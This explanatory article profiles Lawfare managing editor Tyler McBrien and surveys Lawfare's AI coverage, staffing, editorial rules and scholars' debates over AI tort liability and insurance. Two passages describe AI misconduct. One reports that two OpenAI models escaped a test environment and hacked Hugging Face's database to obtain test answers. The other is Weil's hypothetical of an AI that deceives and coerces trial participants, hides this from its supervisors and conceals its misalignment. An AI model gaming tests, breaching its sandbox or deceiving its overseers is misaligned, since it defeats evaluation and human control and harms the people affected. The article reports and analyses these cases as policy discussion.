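# Tyler McBrien and Lawfare's coverage of AI law and policy

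## Who McBrien is and who runs AI coverage at Lawfare

Tyler McBrien is the managing editor of Lawfare, a non-profit American online publication on national security, law and policy. The Lawfare Institute produces it in Washington in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a think tank. AI has become a regular subject, with legal scholars and policy researchers writing about who should pay when an AI system does harm and whether Congress or the states should regulate the companies that build such systems. As managing editor, McBrien is in charge of how articles move from submission to publication. Other people, most of them law professors, publicly lead Lawfare's work on AI.

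Benjamin Wittes, Jack Goldsmith and Robert Chesney started Lawfare as a blog in September 2010. Wittes had written editorials for the Washington Post. Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, had headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, and Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, had served on a detention policy task force under Barack Obama. In an essay on the twentieth anniversary of the September 11 attacks, Lawfare said its main early focus was the legal and policy questions the attacks had raised. The founders took the name from Charles Dunlap, a general who defined "lawfare" in a 2001 paper as the "use of law as a weapon of war" (The American Prospect, 2010). People also use the word for lawsuits and prosecutions aimed at political opponents, but the publication's name is unrelated to that use.

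Lawfare outgrew the blog format. In a retrospective for the site, Wittes listed things he had never imagined doing, among them a daily podcast, books, several series of academic papers and a fellow in Kyiv. By 2023 he was calling the site a "full-featured multimedia magazine". Lawfare already had podcasts, a research arm and a habit of taking on fellows when it began working on AI, and its AI work has used all of these.

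### McBrien's career

McBrien's background is in foreign policy and magazine writing. According to his official Lawfare biography, *Tyler McBrien*, he worked as an editor with the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and has a master's degree in international relations from the University of Chicago. He also spent time in South Africa with the education group Equal Education on a Princeton in Africa fellowship. A contributor's note in the environmental magazine Atmos, also titled *Tyler McBrien*, lists freelance work for the Brennan Center for Justice, the Solutions Journalism Network and Tactical Tech.

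McBrien became managing editor in the first half of 2022. *Come Work With Us* (Orpett, 2022) advertised the job on 31 January, and *Rational Security 2.0* (Jurecic, Anderson and McBrien, 2022), a podcast on the week's news, introduced him as "Lawfare's new Managing Editor" on 6 July. Quinta Jurecic, one of the hosts of that episode, had held the post until 2021. McBrien still held it on 3 December 2026, when he appeared with Tabatabai (2026) in *Rational Security* and the episode notes gave his title as managing editor.

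Orpett asked applicants for at least a year of editorial experience, skill in managing people, and work experience related to national security, law or foreign policy. Familiarity with legal research was "helpful but not required". The advertisement, which came out ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, did not mention AI. Lawfare hired McBrien to run a national security publication, and its AI coverage developed after he joined.

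McBrien writes mostly about subjects other than AI. His author page at The Intercept lists a 2024-25 fellowship from the Law & Justice Journalism Project and articles in the New York Times, The Atlantic, Foreign Policy, Mother Jones and elsewhere. For The Baffler, he traced how the hollow-point bullet, once a humanitarian concern, became the standard choice of American police. He co-hosts *Escalation*, a narrative podcast on the history of relations between the United States and Ukraine, with Anastasiia Lapatina, Lawfare's Ukraine fellow. Lawfare's episode notes for the series mistakenly call him "Managing Director", a different job held by Patrick Cole. McBrien has also interviewed guests about AI for Lawfare's podcasts, but his biographies don't present AI as his specialty.

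### The staff and who answers to whom

The list of staff that Lawfare had on its site in July 2026 separates the people who run the publication day to day from those who write and broadcast on particular subjects. These are the posts that matter for AI coverage:

| Post | Holder, July 2026 | Outside employer or affiliation |
|---|---|---|
| Editor in chief | Benjamin Wittes | Brookings Institution |
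| Executive editor | Natalie Orpett | None given |
| Managing editor | Tyler McBrien | None given |
| Associate editors | Peter Beck, Katherine Pompilio | None given |
| Research director and senior editor | Alan Rozenshtein | University of Minnesota Law School |
| Senior editor | Kevin Frazier | University of Texas School of Law |
| Senior editor | Kate Klonick | St. John's University School of Law |
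| Tarbell fellow | Jakub Kraus | None given |

Seven more senior editors cover other fields, and a third associate editor, Anna Hickey, handles communications. Lawfare also has two foreign policy editors and a book review editor, but no AI editor.

As managing editor, McBrien is in the middle of Lawfare's editorial hierarchy. Wittes (2021) wrote in *Welcoming Natalie Orpett* that Orpett, who became executive editor that August, would "supervise our growing editorial team". Her 2022 advertisement for a managing editor placed the role under herself and Wittes. The managing editor would run the submissions process, assign pieces to associate editors and interns, and manage the publication schedule. They would also solicit articles to fill gaps in Lawfare's coverage and personally edit some of the urgent or high-profile ones. Writing for the site was optional.

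The arrangement below him looks much the same four years later. In July 2026, *Come Work With Us* (McBrien, 2026) advertised for a new associate editor who would work "at the direction of the managing editor", reviewing and soliciting submissions, preparing accepted pieces for publication and helping set the schedule. So McBrien had a say in which articles Lawfare sought and when they ran, and he shared the work with junior staff below him and two editors above. The job description doesn't show who handled any given article on AI, but since the work was shared, it is unsafe to assume that McBrien commissioned or edited every one that appeared while he was managing editor.

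Lawfare's *Masthead* lists more than sixty contributing editors, a much larger group than the staff. They are affiliated with the publication but are outside its daily chain of command, and nearly all have jobs at universities, law firms or think tanks. Several work on AI or related subjects, including Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and co-director of the Center for Law and AI Risk; Chinmayi Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham; and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at the Harvard Kennedy School.

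Each list reflects a single date. By late October, Kraus may have had a successor, and there may have been other changes. *Intern with Lawfare!* (Hill, 2026), a recruiting notice, was bylined by Hill, Peter Beck and Athena Smith, and neither Hill nor Smith had been on the July list.

### Who leads on AI

Three of the senior editors, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Klonick, are the public faces of the AI work. Rozenshtein has the widest remit because he is also research director. He came to AI from technology law and from national security work as a Justice Department lawyer. In an episode of Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*, he interviews Justin Curl, a Harvard law student, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, about their Lawfare research report, "AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper".

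Frazier is the only senior editor whose entry on the staff list mentions AI; it describes him as the AI Innovation and Law Fellow at Texas. The notes to a conversation between Frazier, Rozenshtein and Labenz (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, also list him as director of the law school's AI Innovation and Law Program and as a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors rapid technological development. Klonick's part is most visible on the podcast, where she and Frazier interviewed Marietje Schaake about how American AI policy looks from Europe.

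All three hold academic posts elsewhere, while the list gives no outside employer for McBrien or the associate editors. When Frazier or Rozenshtein takes a position on an AI bill, he does so as a scholar with a research agenda and other affiliations, and his position does not commit McBrien or Lawfare.

### The launch of *Scaling Laws*

The clearest date in the growth of the coverage is 2 July 2025, when Frazier and Rozenshtein (2025), in *Lawfare Presents*, announced *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy that Lawfare makes with the University of Texas School of Law. Frazier works at the school, and Chesney, the Lawfare founder, is a professor there. The podcast is named after the AI research term for the regular relations between a model's performance and the amount of data and computing power used to train it.

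The first episode of *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025) discussed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress had just rejected. The guests were Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Episodes over the following months, listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Scaling Laws*, covered the legality of President Trump's deal with the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the use of agency law (the rules on when one party is legally responsible for another's acts) for AI agents, and OpenAI's internal testing of its models. Sayash Kapoor also came on to discuss skepticism toward artificial general intelligence.

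Some of this was under way before Lawfare launched its AI podcast, *Scaling Laws*. By the start of 2025, Lawfare had signed up to host an AI reporter through the Tarbell fellowship. When the show began, Frazier was already a senior editor and Rozenshtein was already research director. Rozenshtein's appointment was probably recent, because Lawfare's notes to a September 2024 episode introduced Rozenshtein only as a senior editor. This is weak evidence, since podcast notes often shorten a guest's titles. The *Scaling Laws* feed still has the web address of an older series, *Arbiters of Truth*, so counting its episodes would make the AI show look older than it is.

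Lawfare's datable build-up in AI coverage came around 2025, when it gave AI its own program and took on a reporter for the subject. By autumn 2026, the program's people were also covering AI on the main podcast, *Lawfare Daily*. On 29 September, Frazier led a discussion there with Purser (2026) about the changing mood on AI risk, joined by a state legislator who had become a *Scaling Laws* co-host. After the November midterm elections, the show recorded an episode before an audience at Georgetown about what the results meant for AI policy. McBrien appears in neither the launch announcement nor the notes to these episodes. His formal duties include contributing to podcasts, but Frazier and Rozenshtein appear to be the founders of *Scaling Laws*.

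### The Tarbell fellowship and other money

Kraus came to Lawfare through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that trains reporters to cover AI and pays for them to work at established newsrooms. Its 2025 hosts included Lawfare, TIME, The Verge and MIT Technology Review. Placements that year lasted nine months and could be extended up to two years.

The notice for the following class, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, describes ten weeks of training, a week-long meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area and nine months in a newsroom. Fellows receive $60,000 to $80,000, depending on where they live, or $90,000 to $110,000 if they have five or more years' experience. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*, gave the same figures and described the stipend as support for the placement. These are large sums for a small publication.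 In July 2026 McBrien offered a new associate editor $48,800 to $60,000, so the top of that range equalled the lowest Tarbell stipend.

Lawfare's biography of Kraus, *Jakub Kraus*, describes his job there as writing about artificial intelligence but names no articles. Before Lawfare, he worked at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, where he wrote the newsletter *AI Policy Weekly* and hosted a podcast. He was on Lawfare's staff list in July 2026 and has since become an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI.

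Tarbell has recruited among people who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI, arguing that too few of them go into journalism, and Kraus worked for organizations with that concern before and after his time at Lawfare. Frazier, by contrast, has a fellowship at the Abundance Institute, which favors fewer restraints on the technology. These ties, which Lawfare discloses in its biographies, are a reason to check an author's affiliations before relying on an article, but they are poor evidence that any funder steered what Lawfare published.

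The Tarbell placement is also the only disclosed outside support specifically for AI work. Frazier and Rozenshtein announced the Texas partnership without disclosing financial terms. Lawfare's larger known grants are not specifically for AI. In July 2021 the Hewlett Foundation awarded it $1.05 million over three years for general operating costs. The grant record, Hewlett Foundation's *Lawfare*, lists the award under the foundation's cybersecurity program and mentions pandemic response but not AI. A database of tax filings, Grantable's *Lawfare Institute*, lists $4.6 million from 18 funders between 2018 and 2024, including $2.1 million from Hewlett, $745,000 from the Knight Foundation and $505,000 from the Pritzker Military Foundation. Such filings become public late, so a grant for AI made in 2025 or 2026, when the coverage was growing fastest, might not appear yet.

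## How an AI article is edited and what McBrien's part is known to be

Lawfare has no separate rules for articles about AI. A law professor writing about chatbots gets the same *Editorial Guidelines* as a former official writing about sanctions. Much of what the guidelines discourage is habitual among legal scholars or policy advocates, and people from both groups write about AI for the site.

### The rules for articles

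Lawfare requires the core of an article to be legal or policy analysis, observation or explanation, not grand theory with "a side of legal doctrine". An author worried about AI risk can easily miss this requirement by starting from general claims about what very capable systems would do and reaching the law only at the end. The author would have to build the article around something like a statute, a court decision, an agency's powers or a choice between policies.

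Authors must also treat opposing views fairly and put accuracy and thoroughness ahead of winning the argument. Lawfare "almost never" runs op-eds or articles that sound like them. Authors still don't have to be neutral, since Lawfare's guidelines also call for "a snappy argument" near the top, in a journalistic opening.

Most articles are 1,500 to 3,000 words long, far shorter than a typical law review article. Authors use links instead of footnotes, and Lawfare encourages them to link often so that readers can check or learn more. It also asks them to use plain English instead of section numbers from the U.S. Code, avoid "supra" and "infra", and use very little Latin. They should usually avoid even "dicta", which means remarks in a judgment that don't bind later courts. Lawfare's intended readers are patient with complexity but aren't experts.

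Two stock phrases are unwelcome: "In this article, I will" and "Congress must act to", followed by the author's favorite niche issue. Lawfare still publishes plenty of recommendations. For example, the summary of an article on the personal data that federal law enforcement buys ends "Congress should require transparency."

Authors keep their copyright, but Lawfare has the exclusive right to publish the piece for the first ninety days. During that time, someone who writes about a pending AI bill can't publish the same article on a think tank's site unless Lawfare agrees in writing.

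### An invented example: licensing frontier models

In this invented example, a policy researcher submits a 900-word draft called "Congress Must License Frontier AI Now". The researcher warns that the most capable AI models could soon help people build weapons and that the models' developers can't police themselves, and ends by demanding that Congress create an independent agency to license the models.

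The draft is too short and reads like an op-ed, but its bigger problem is that it contains almost no law. The author hasn't said whether a company would need the license to train a model, release it or sell access to it. The author also hasn't explained which models would be covered, what the agency would have to find before refusing a license, or whether a company could appeal. Answering those questions would add most of the missing length.

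The independent agency is also a problem. *Trump v. Slaughter* is a Supreme Court case about the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. According to the summary of *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, an article listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech*, the decision rules out an independent federal AI agency, which had been one of the most popular proposals for governing the technology. The researcher would have to explain why that reading is wrong or defend licensing by officials who answer to the president.

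Lawfare has published an article arguing that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test. According to its Lawfare summary, *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* raises the same objection to regulating the contents of the documents that set out developers' values for their models. A license that depended on either kind of requirement would face this objection. A fair treatment of opponents would also answer the complaint that licensing favors large companies, which can afford the paperwork, and does little about models that foreign developers release for anyone to download.

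The draft could also use a news event. Anderson, Curlee and colleagues (2026), in *The “Predestination” Edition*, of *Rational Security* discussed one that would fit. Days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, and the company had to disable it worldwide. The administration said Anthropic had recklessly refused to fix a dangerous jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the order a misunderstanding. A revised opening might read:

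> In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off its newest model. A licensing law could spell out when the government may do that and how a company can appeal. It would also give that power to officials the president can fire.

The finished article could still recommend licensing. It would need to be perhaps twice as long, with links to the court's decision and the Commerce Department's order, and the researcher would probably have had to drop the proposal for an independent agency.

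### The rules on using AI

Lawfare does not accept articles that generative AI has "primarily authored". Authors may use AI for research and help with drafting if they follow good scholarly and journalistic practice, which includes making sure the result is accurate. They may tell readers they used it, but they don't have to.

Lawfare is stricter about sources. Authors generally can't cite AI-generated material. They can make an exception for something like an AI analysis of a very large body of data, but they must then disclose that AI produced it, describe the method and explain why AI was appropriate. The researcher in the invented example could use a chatbot to find state licensing bills, then read the bills and link to them, without disclosing anything. If the article reported that 40 out of 1,000 bills required a license, and a model had counted them, the researcher would have to disclose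 that and explain how the count was done.

The weak point is the word "primarily", which Lawfare does not define. If an author has a model write a full draft and then reworks half of it, it isn't clear which side of the line the article falls on. Because disclosure is optional, readers can't tell how much AI was used in an article, and editors have to rely largely on what authors tell them. The rule on sources is easier to enforce because editors can check the links.

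Lawfare prefers to illustrate articles with real photographs. It will consider an AI-generated image if a suitable photograph is particularly hard to find and the image is particularly relevant to the text, and it always labels such images as AI-generated. The temptation to use them is greatest for articles about AI, a subject with little to photograph. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, used a photograph of the Davos pavilion of Palantir, a defense software company.

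### McBrien's interviews on military AI

McBrien's own AI work consists mostly of interviews, and the main ones are about war. *Governing the Use of Autonomous Weapons and AI in Warfare* (McBrien, Kahn and Patja, 2024), published on 1 March 2024, is a podcast interview with Lauren Kahn, who studies military AI at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Jen Patja edits the podcast. Israel's air war in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 prompted the interview. By mid-December Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, and the military said it had selected many of them using an AI system it called "The Gospel". Other militaries had already used AI in combat, but the number of civilian casualties alarmed many people.

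Lawfare's summary of the episode lists the subjects McBrien covered but not the wording of his questions. He and Kahn discussed how armed forces use and are likely to use AI-enabled and autonomous weapons, and what rules apply. They went through some "nightmare scenarios". Kahn explained why she was still hopeful about responsible uses of AI in defense, and why she preferred confidence-building measures and other incremental steps to an outright ban.

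Confidence-building measures are arrangements that make states more predictable to one another, such as regular exchanges about military doctrine. The notes to the Lawfare episode link to an earlier Foreign Affairs article, *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, in which Kahn (2023) explained why she wanted them. She argued that existing military technology relies on a human to make life-and-death decisions on the spot or at least in real time. AI systems depend less on that human, and future ones may not need one at all. That makes it unclear who is accountable, and states have no agreed procedure for when something goes wrong. Kahn thought accidents were inevitable, so she wanted a framework that would give governments a way to step back from an unwanted conflict.

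Another Lawfare article gives a reason to doubt that this will be easy. AI has so many uses that owning it reveals little about a state's plans, which makes it easier for the state to lie about them. This is a difficulty for Kahn's approach, but it would probably be worse for a ban, which would depend on catching violators. Her proposal also has little to do with the events that prompted the interview. Confidence-building measures are meant to stop accidents from starting wars between states, whereas the alarm over The Gospel was about civilians dying in a war already under way. A ban on autonomous weapons might not have helped either, because it would not obviously cover software that picks targets.

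The summary attributes the case against a ban to Kahn and records no view of McBrien's. *The Rise of the Military-Technology Complex with Bernice Yeung* (McBrien, Yeung and Patja, 2026), released on 5 August 2026 with an automatic transcript, shows more of McBrien's thinking. Yeung, an investigative journalist at Berkeley, had written about how Silicon Valley and the Pentagon drifted apart after the Cold War and came back together. McBrien asked her how that had happened, how close the two could get, and whether that would be good or bad.

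In between, he said that defense money "can create all sorts of incentives, not all of them good or truthful". He recalled interviewing the journalist Jonathan Guyer in about 2022 about a Vox article on the start-up Rebellion Defense. According to McBrien, Guyer had argued that the company often labeled products as AI without having the technology to justify it. McBrien compared this to the case of Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos and was convicted of fraud. He also said innovation and safety were often in tension. He thought many Silicon Valley leaders would "throw the guardrails off", but "to the Pentagon's credit" many people in the military would be wary of moving too fast.

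McBrien asked Yeung how she had dealt with founders who have a financial interest in making their technology sound good. She said she had tried to add up the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI but came to see it as a "fool's errand". Contracts described AI in many different ways, and some companies had "AI" in their names though it was unclear what they did for the government. She ended up focusing on companies that sold AI for warfare. Yeung, not McBrien, also asked whether anyone would push back against the industry's growing lobbying. McBrien's remarks show distrust of sales talk and some sympathy for military caution, but they don't include a position on AI liability, licensing or any bill.

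### Panels on AI news

McBrien has also talked about AI on *Rational Security*. In September 2024, he and two others judged their colleagues' provocative opinions, including one about treating AI systems like wild animals, in *The "Third Anniversary Hot Take Takedown, Comeuppance" Edition* (Rozenshtein, Jurecic and colleagues, 2024). In July 2025, he joined a panel about the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in *The “SkrillEx Parte” Edition* (Anderson, Orpett and colleagues, 2025). He was also on the June 2026 panel about Anthropic and the export controls.

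A month later, Lawfare released the episode closest to the liability debate, *The “Hugging Ukraine” Edition*. OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had confirmed that two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face's database to get the answers to the test they were taking. McBrien, Wittes, Frazier and two others discussed how well anyone can control such models and "who should be on the hook when a model goes rogue". The notes to these episodes list the panelists and the questions but not who took which side, so they don't show what McBrien thinks.

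The page for the export-control episode describes Rozenshtein, who was on the panel, as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, on leave from the University of Minnesota. Lawfare may have updated his biography after the recording, so it doesn't prove that he had already joined the company when he discussed its dispute with the government. Anyone citing his comments on Anthropic should check whether he made them before or after he joined.

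McBrien tends not to appear on *Rational Security* episodes devoted entirely to AI. Anderson, Rozenshtein and Frazier (May 2025) discussed the AI news without him in *The “Hi, Robot!” Edition*, and the episode notes called Rozenshtein and Frazier the "AI-oriented" senior editors. Anderson, Frazier and colleagues (2026) did the same a year later in *The “Happy FrAIday” Edition*. McBrien is also not the only person who covers military AI for Lawfare. Klonick interviewed the researcher Steve Feldstein for the site in July 2026 about AI in the Iran war.

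### His hand in other people's articles

McBrien is named on interviews, but Lawfare's article bylines list only the authors, so readers can't see what an editor did on an article. An editor's note at the start of Kraus's review says that he did the work during his Tarbell fellowship and that it does not represent the views of the Center for AI Safety. The note is unsigned, so it doesn't show who at Lawfare added it.

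Neither McBrien's Lawfare biography nor his author page at The Intercept mentions commissioning or editing work on AI. No AI article's author is known to have thanked him for either, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because legal scholars usually thank people in the first footnote and Lawfare articles don't have footnotes.

The remaining evidence of McBrien's part is his job description, which includes soliciting articles and editing some of the prominent ones. Associate editors and interns share the work. According to Hill's recruiting notice, interns work alongside the editorial team to publish experts' analysis.

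McBrien is publicly known to have interviewed people about military AI, joined panels on AI news and directed the associate editors. His position implies that he has run the process behind Lawfare's AI articles since mid-2022 and has probably edited some of the prominent ones himself. It is not known which ones he edited, whether any were his idea, or whether he ever changed an author's argument. It is also unclear how many of the articles came in through Rozenshtein, Frazier or Klonick, who know the field and many of the people writing in it.

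## What Lawfare's authors argued about AI liability and safety institutes

American law has no special rule about who pays when an AI system does harm. Victims have to sue under tort law, which varies by state and which judges developed mostly for people like drivers, landowners and manufacturers. In 2024 and 2025, Lawfare published several articles by outside academics and policy researchers on how well tort law would handle frontier AI companies, and whether lawsuits could make up for the regulation Congress hadn't passed.

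In an early article, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) said they would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They saw lawsuits as a stopgap until regulation arrived and a useful supplement afterwards. Three months later, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argued instead that liability should be the main way to govern AI and that regulation should fill the gaps.

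That September, Lawfare and a Georgetown institute for technology law ran a joint series on AI liability. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) and *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) made rival proposals. The editor's notes on the two essays name both institutions but not who commissioned the series. Chinmayi Sharma, a Lawfare contributing editor, moderated a discussion of AI liability between Sharkey and Choi at a conference that Lawfare co-hosted.

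### What a victim would have to prove

Van der Merwe and his co-authors describe a user who tells a model to make money. The model does so by hacking into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The account owners could try three kinds of claim against the developer.

The default basis for liability is negligence, or carelessness that injures someone. According to Choi, the victims would have to show that the developer more likely than not owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused an injury the law recognizes. Courts usually accept that the duty exists. The main dispute would be over whether the developer had tested and restricted the model as a reasonable developer would. A reasonable developer knows the commonly used techniques but needn't adopt cutting-edge research. Following industry practice is not a complete defense, since a whole industry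 can be lax.

To prove causation, victims must show that they would not have been harmed if the developer had been careful, and that this general kind of harm was foreseeable. Choi doubts that a developer could escape liability by blaming the model's unpredictability, because releasing a volatile system without proper controls is itself careless. Injury could be harder to establish, because courts readily compensate people for bodily harm and property damage but often reject claims for purely economic loss.

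Under strict liability, victims would have to show that the developer's activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the standard examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much it benefits society. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that frontier AI could qualify, but that judges rarely add new activities to the category. Judges also tend not to apply the rule to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control, which would probably help companies that release models for anyone to download.

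Product liability requires proof that the thing was a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Sharkey explains that this liability, often called strict, is fully strict only for manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its blueprint, such as a Coca-Cola bottle with a hairline crack. If the blueprint itself is dangerous, most courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and some make the victim identify a safer alternative. For missing warnings, courts ask whether the manufacturer acted reasonably.

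The bank-hacking model would probably match its developer's specifications exactly, so its victims would have to claim that its design or warnings were defective. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, finds this unsatisfactory because most harmful AI outputs come from training. He suggests that courts could treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable for it.

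The law is also unsettled on whether AI is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, people who fell badly ill after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* sued its publisher. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because the ideas in a book aren't a product, though other courts had held that aeronautical charts are. Someone has since been hospitalized because an AI system misidentified a mushroom. Sharkey thinks courts should ask whether the technology is mass-produced and exposes many people to harm, rather than whether its output is more like a chart or a book. Under that test, ChatGPT would count as a product, while a model tuned on one law firm's files might be a service.

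Courts have moved some way toward this view. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog on product litigation, noted that recent decisions had let product claims against software and AI systems proceed. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) describes Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google, which survived a motion to dismiss. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot, died by suicide.

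Choi objects that product liability focuses on the technology and lets the people who built it off too lightly. He would judge AI developers somewhat as courts judge doctors, by the customs of their profession, because the field hasn't agreed on what reasonable practice is. Experts would have to testify about those customs, and juries could still punish obviously bad practice. But a handful of companies set the customs in frontier AI. Van der Merwe and his co-authors warn that many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to those companies, which would make independent expert witnesses hard to find.

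### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

All three kinds of claim give companies too little reason to be careful when the potential harm is enormous. A company worth $50 billion can't pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the last $950 billion doesn't deter it. Weil adds that after a bad enough disaster there might be no working courts to order payment. He proposes that courts collect earlier, by adding punitive damages when a system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. Those damages would cover the risk of the catastrophe that didn't happen.

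Suppose each deployment of a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 million per deployment. Suppose also that one deployment in 1,000 leads to a related accident that the company can afford to pay for. The extra damages for each accident would then be:

$$\frac{\text{chance of catastrophe} \times \text{size of loss}}{\text{chance of a payable accident}} = \frac{0.000001 \times \$1\text{ trillion}}{0.001} = \$1\text{ billion}$$

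A company that pays $1 billion once in every 1,000 deployments pays $1 million per deployment on average, the same as the risk it creates. If it could remove the risk for $400,000 per deployment, it would save money by doing so.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives another $20 million, or 200 times the ordinary damages.

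These figures leave out the last step of the calculation above. A $2 billion award matches the risk only if deployment is certain to lead to an accident and a successful lawsuit. If only one deployment in ten led to both, the award would have to be $20 billion.

The rarer these smaller accidents are, the larger each award must be. In the first example, if they happened only once in a million deployments, each would require $1 trillion in punitive damages, which the company couldn't pay either. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such warnings are unlikely, and that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent catastrophes. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but his clinical trial example suggests a reason to expect the first. He says the system could have done far more damage by hiding its misalignment until it had a better opportunity. A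 system that did so would give few warnings.

### The main objections

Weil's juries would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and any mistake would directly change the award. If the true risk in the first example is one in ten million instead of one in a million, the company pays ten times too much. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. The jury would have that advantage, but it would also have to put a figure on the risk, while a regulator who requires a safety test only has to decide that the risk justifies the cost of the test.

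Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and judges are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the victim's loss. Weil says state courts have the power to change the malice or recklessness requirement, and legislatures could enact the whole scheme. He prefers legislation because companies would know the rules before anyone was hurt.

Ordinary claims may fail on causation before punitive damages come up. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved, and several companies may have contributed to the system. Herbosch borrows a partial solution from medical malpractice. If better treatment would have given a patient a 30 percent chance of avoiding $100,000 of harm, some courts award $30,000 for the lost chance. Courts could do the same where careful training might have prevented an AI error, though the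 victim would still need evidence of the percentage.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that strict liability could keep useful products off the market. Imagine a product that would earn its developer $10 million, bring other people $50 million in benefits and cause $20 million in harm. Society would gain $40 million overall, but a developer who had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million and wouldn't release it. Weil would make the developer pay for the harm and use subsidies to reward the wider benefits. The government would then have to work out which products deserve support, which is similar to a problem he thinks regulators would handle badly. Herbosch would sometimes let society bear part of the risk, because products such as self-driving cars may bring most of their benefits later.

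Choi and Weil disagree most directly about whether strict liability is useful when nobody knows how to make a system safe. Choi argues that it is useful when developers know better than anyone else how to prevent harm, but that it only penalizes them if they don't know how to do so at a reasonable cost. Weil sees that ignorance as a reason to adopt strict liability, since negligence law requires companies only to follow established practices and gives them little reason to discover better ones. Which view is right depends largely on whether companies could find better safety methods if they had to pay for failures.

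### Whether insurers can do the job

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A company couldn't deploy a model unless it found an insurer to cover it at an affordable price or raised enough capital to cover it itself. Victims could then be compensated even if the developer became insolvent, at least up to the limit of the coverage, and an insurer more cautious than the developer would have a say in deployment.

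In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue from the history of cyber insurance that liability and insurance would not do enough to make AI safe. In 2012, officials at the Department of Homeland Security hoped insurers would discover which security measures worked and charge less to companies that used them. But most insurers based their prices on a customer's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires that couldn't show whether a company had set up its protections properly, and a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. AI is harder to inspect, and because many businesses rely on the same few models, one fault could produce claims from all of those businesses at once. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to start requiring incident reports, audits and tests.

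*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026), first published on Lawfare, is a reply to them. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he finished the research before joining it. He says cyber insurers have improved and now scan their customers' systems continuously. He also cites nuclear insurers, who estimated in the 1970s that there would be one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. Their estimate proved about right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. For AI catastrophes, he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which could set standards and inspect its members.

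Trout argues that even crude premiums would help because they rise as a company deploys more AI. But if premiums ignore precautions, a careful company pays as much as a careless one of the same size. Such insurance might slow the industry without making any particular model safer. Coverage may also be hard to buy. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers excluding AI risks from their policies. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, expect AI coverage to grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

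Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 article, has since become more critical of tort law. The article had warned that companies might avoid investigating their models' dangers because the records could help someone sue them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he calls tort liability "actively perverse" in some important respects, since society relies on developers to discover the risks. He says the country urgently needs regulation that lets the government or neutral experts investigate.

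### The Hugging Face lawsuit

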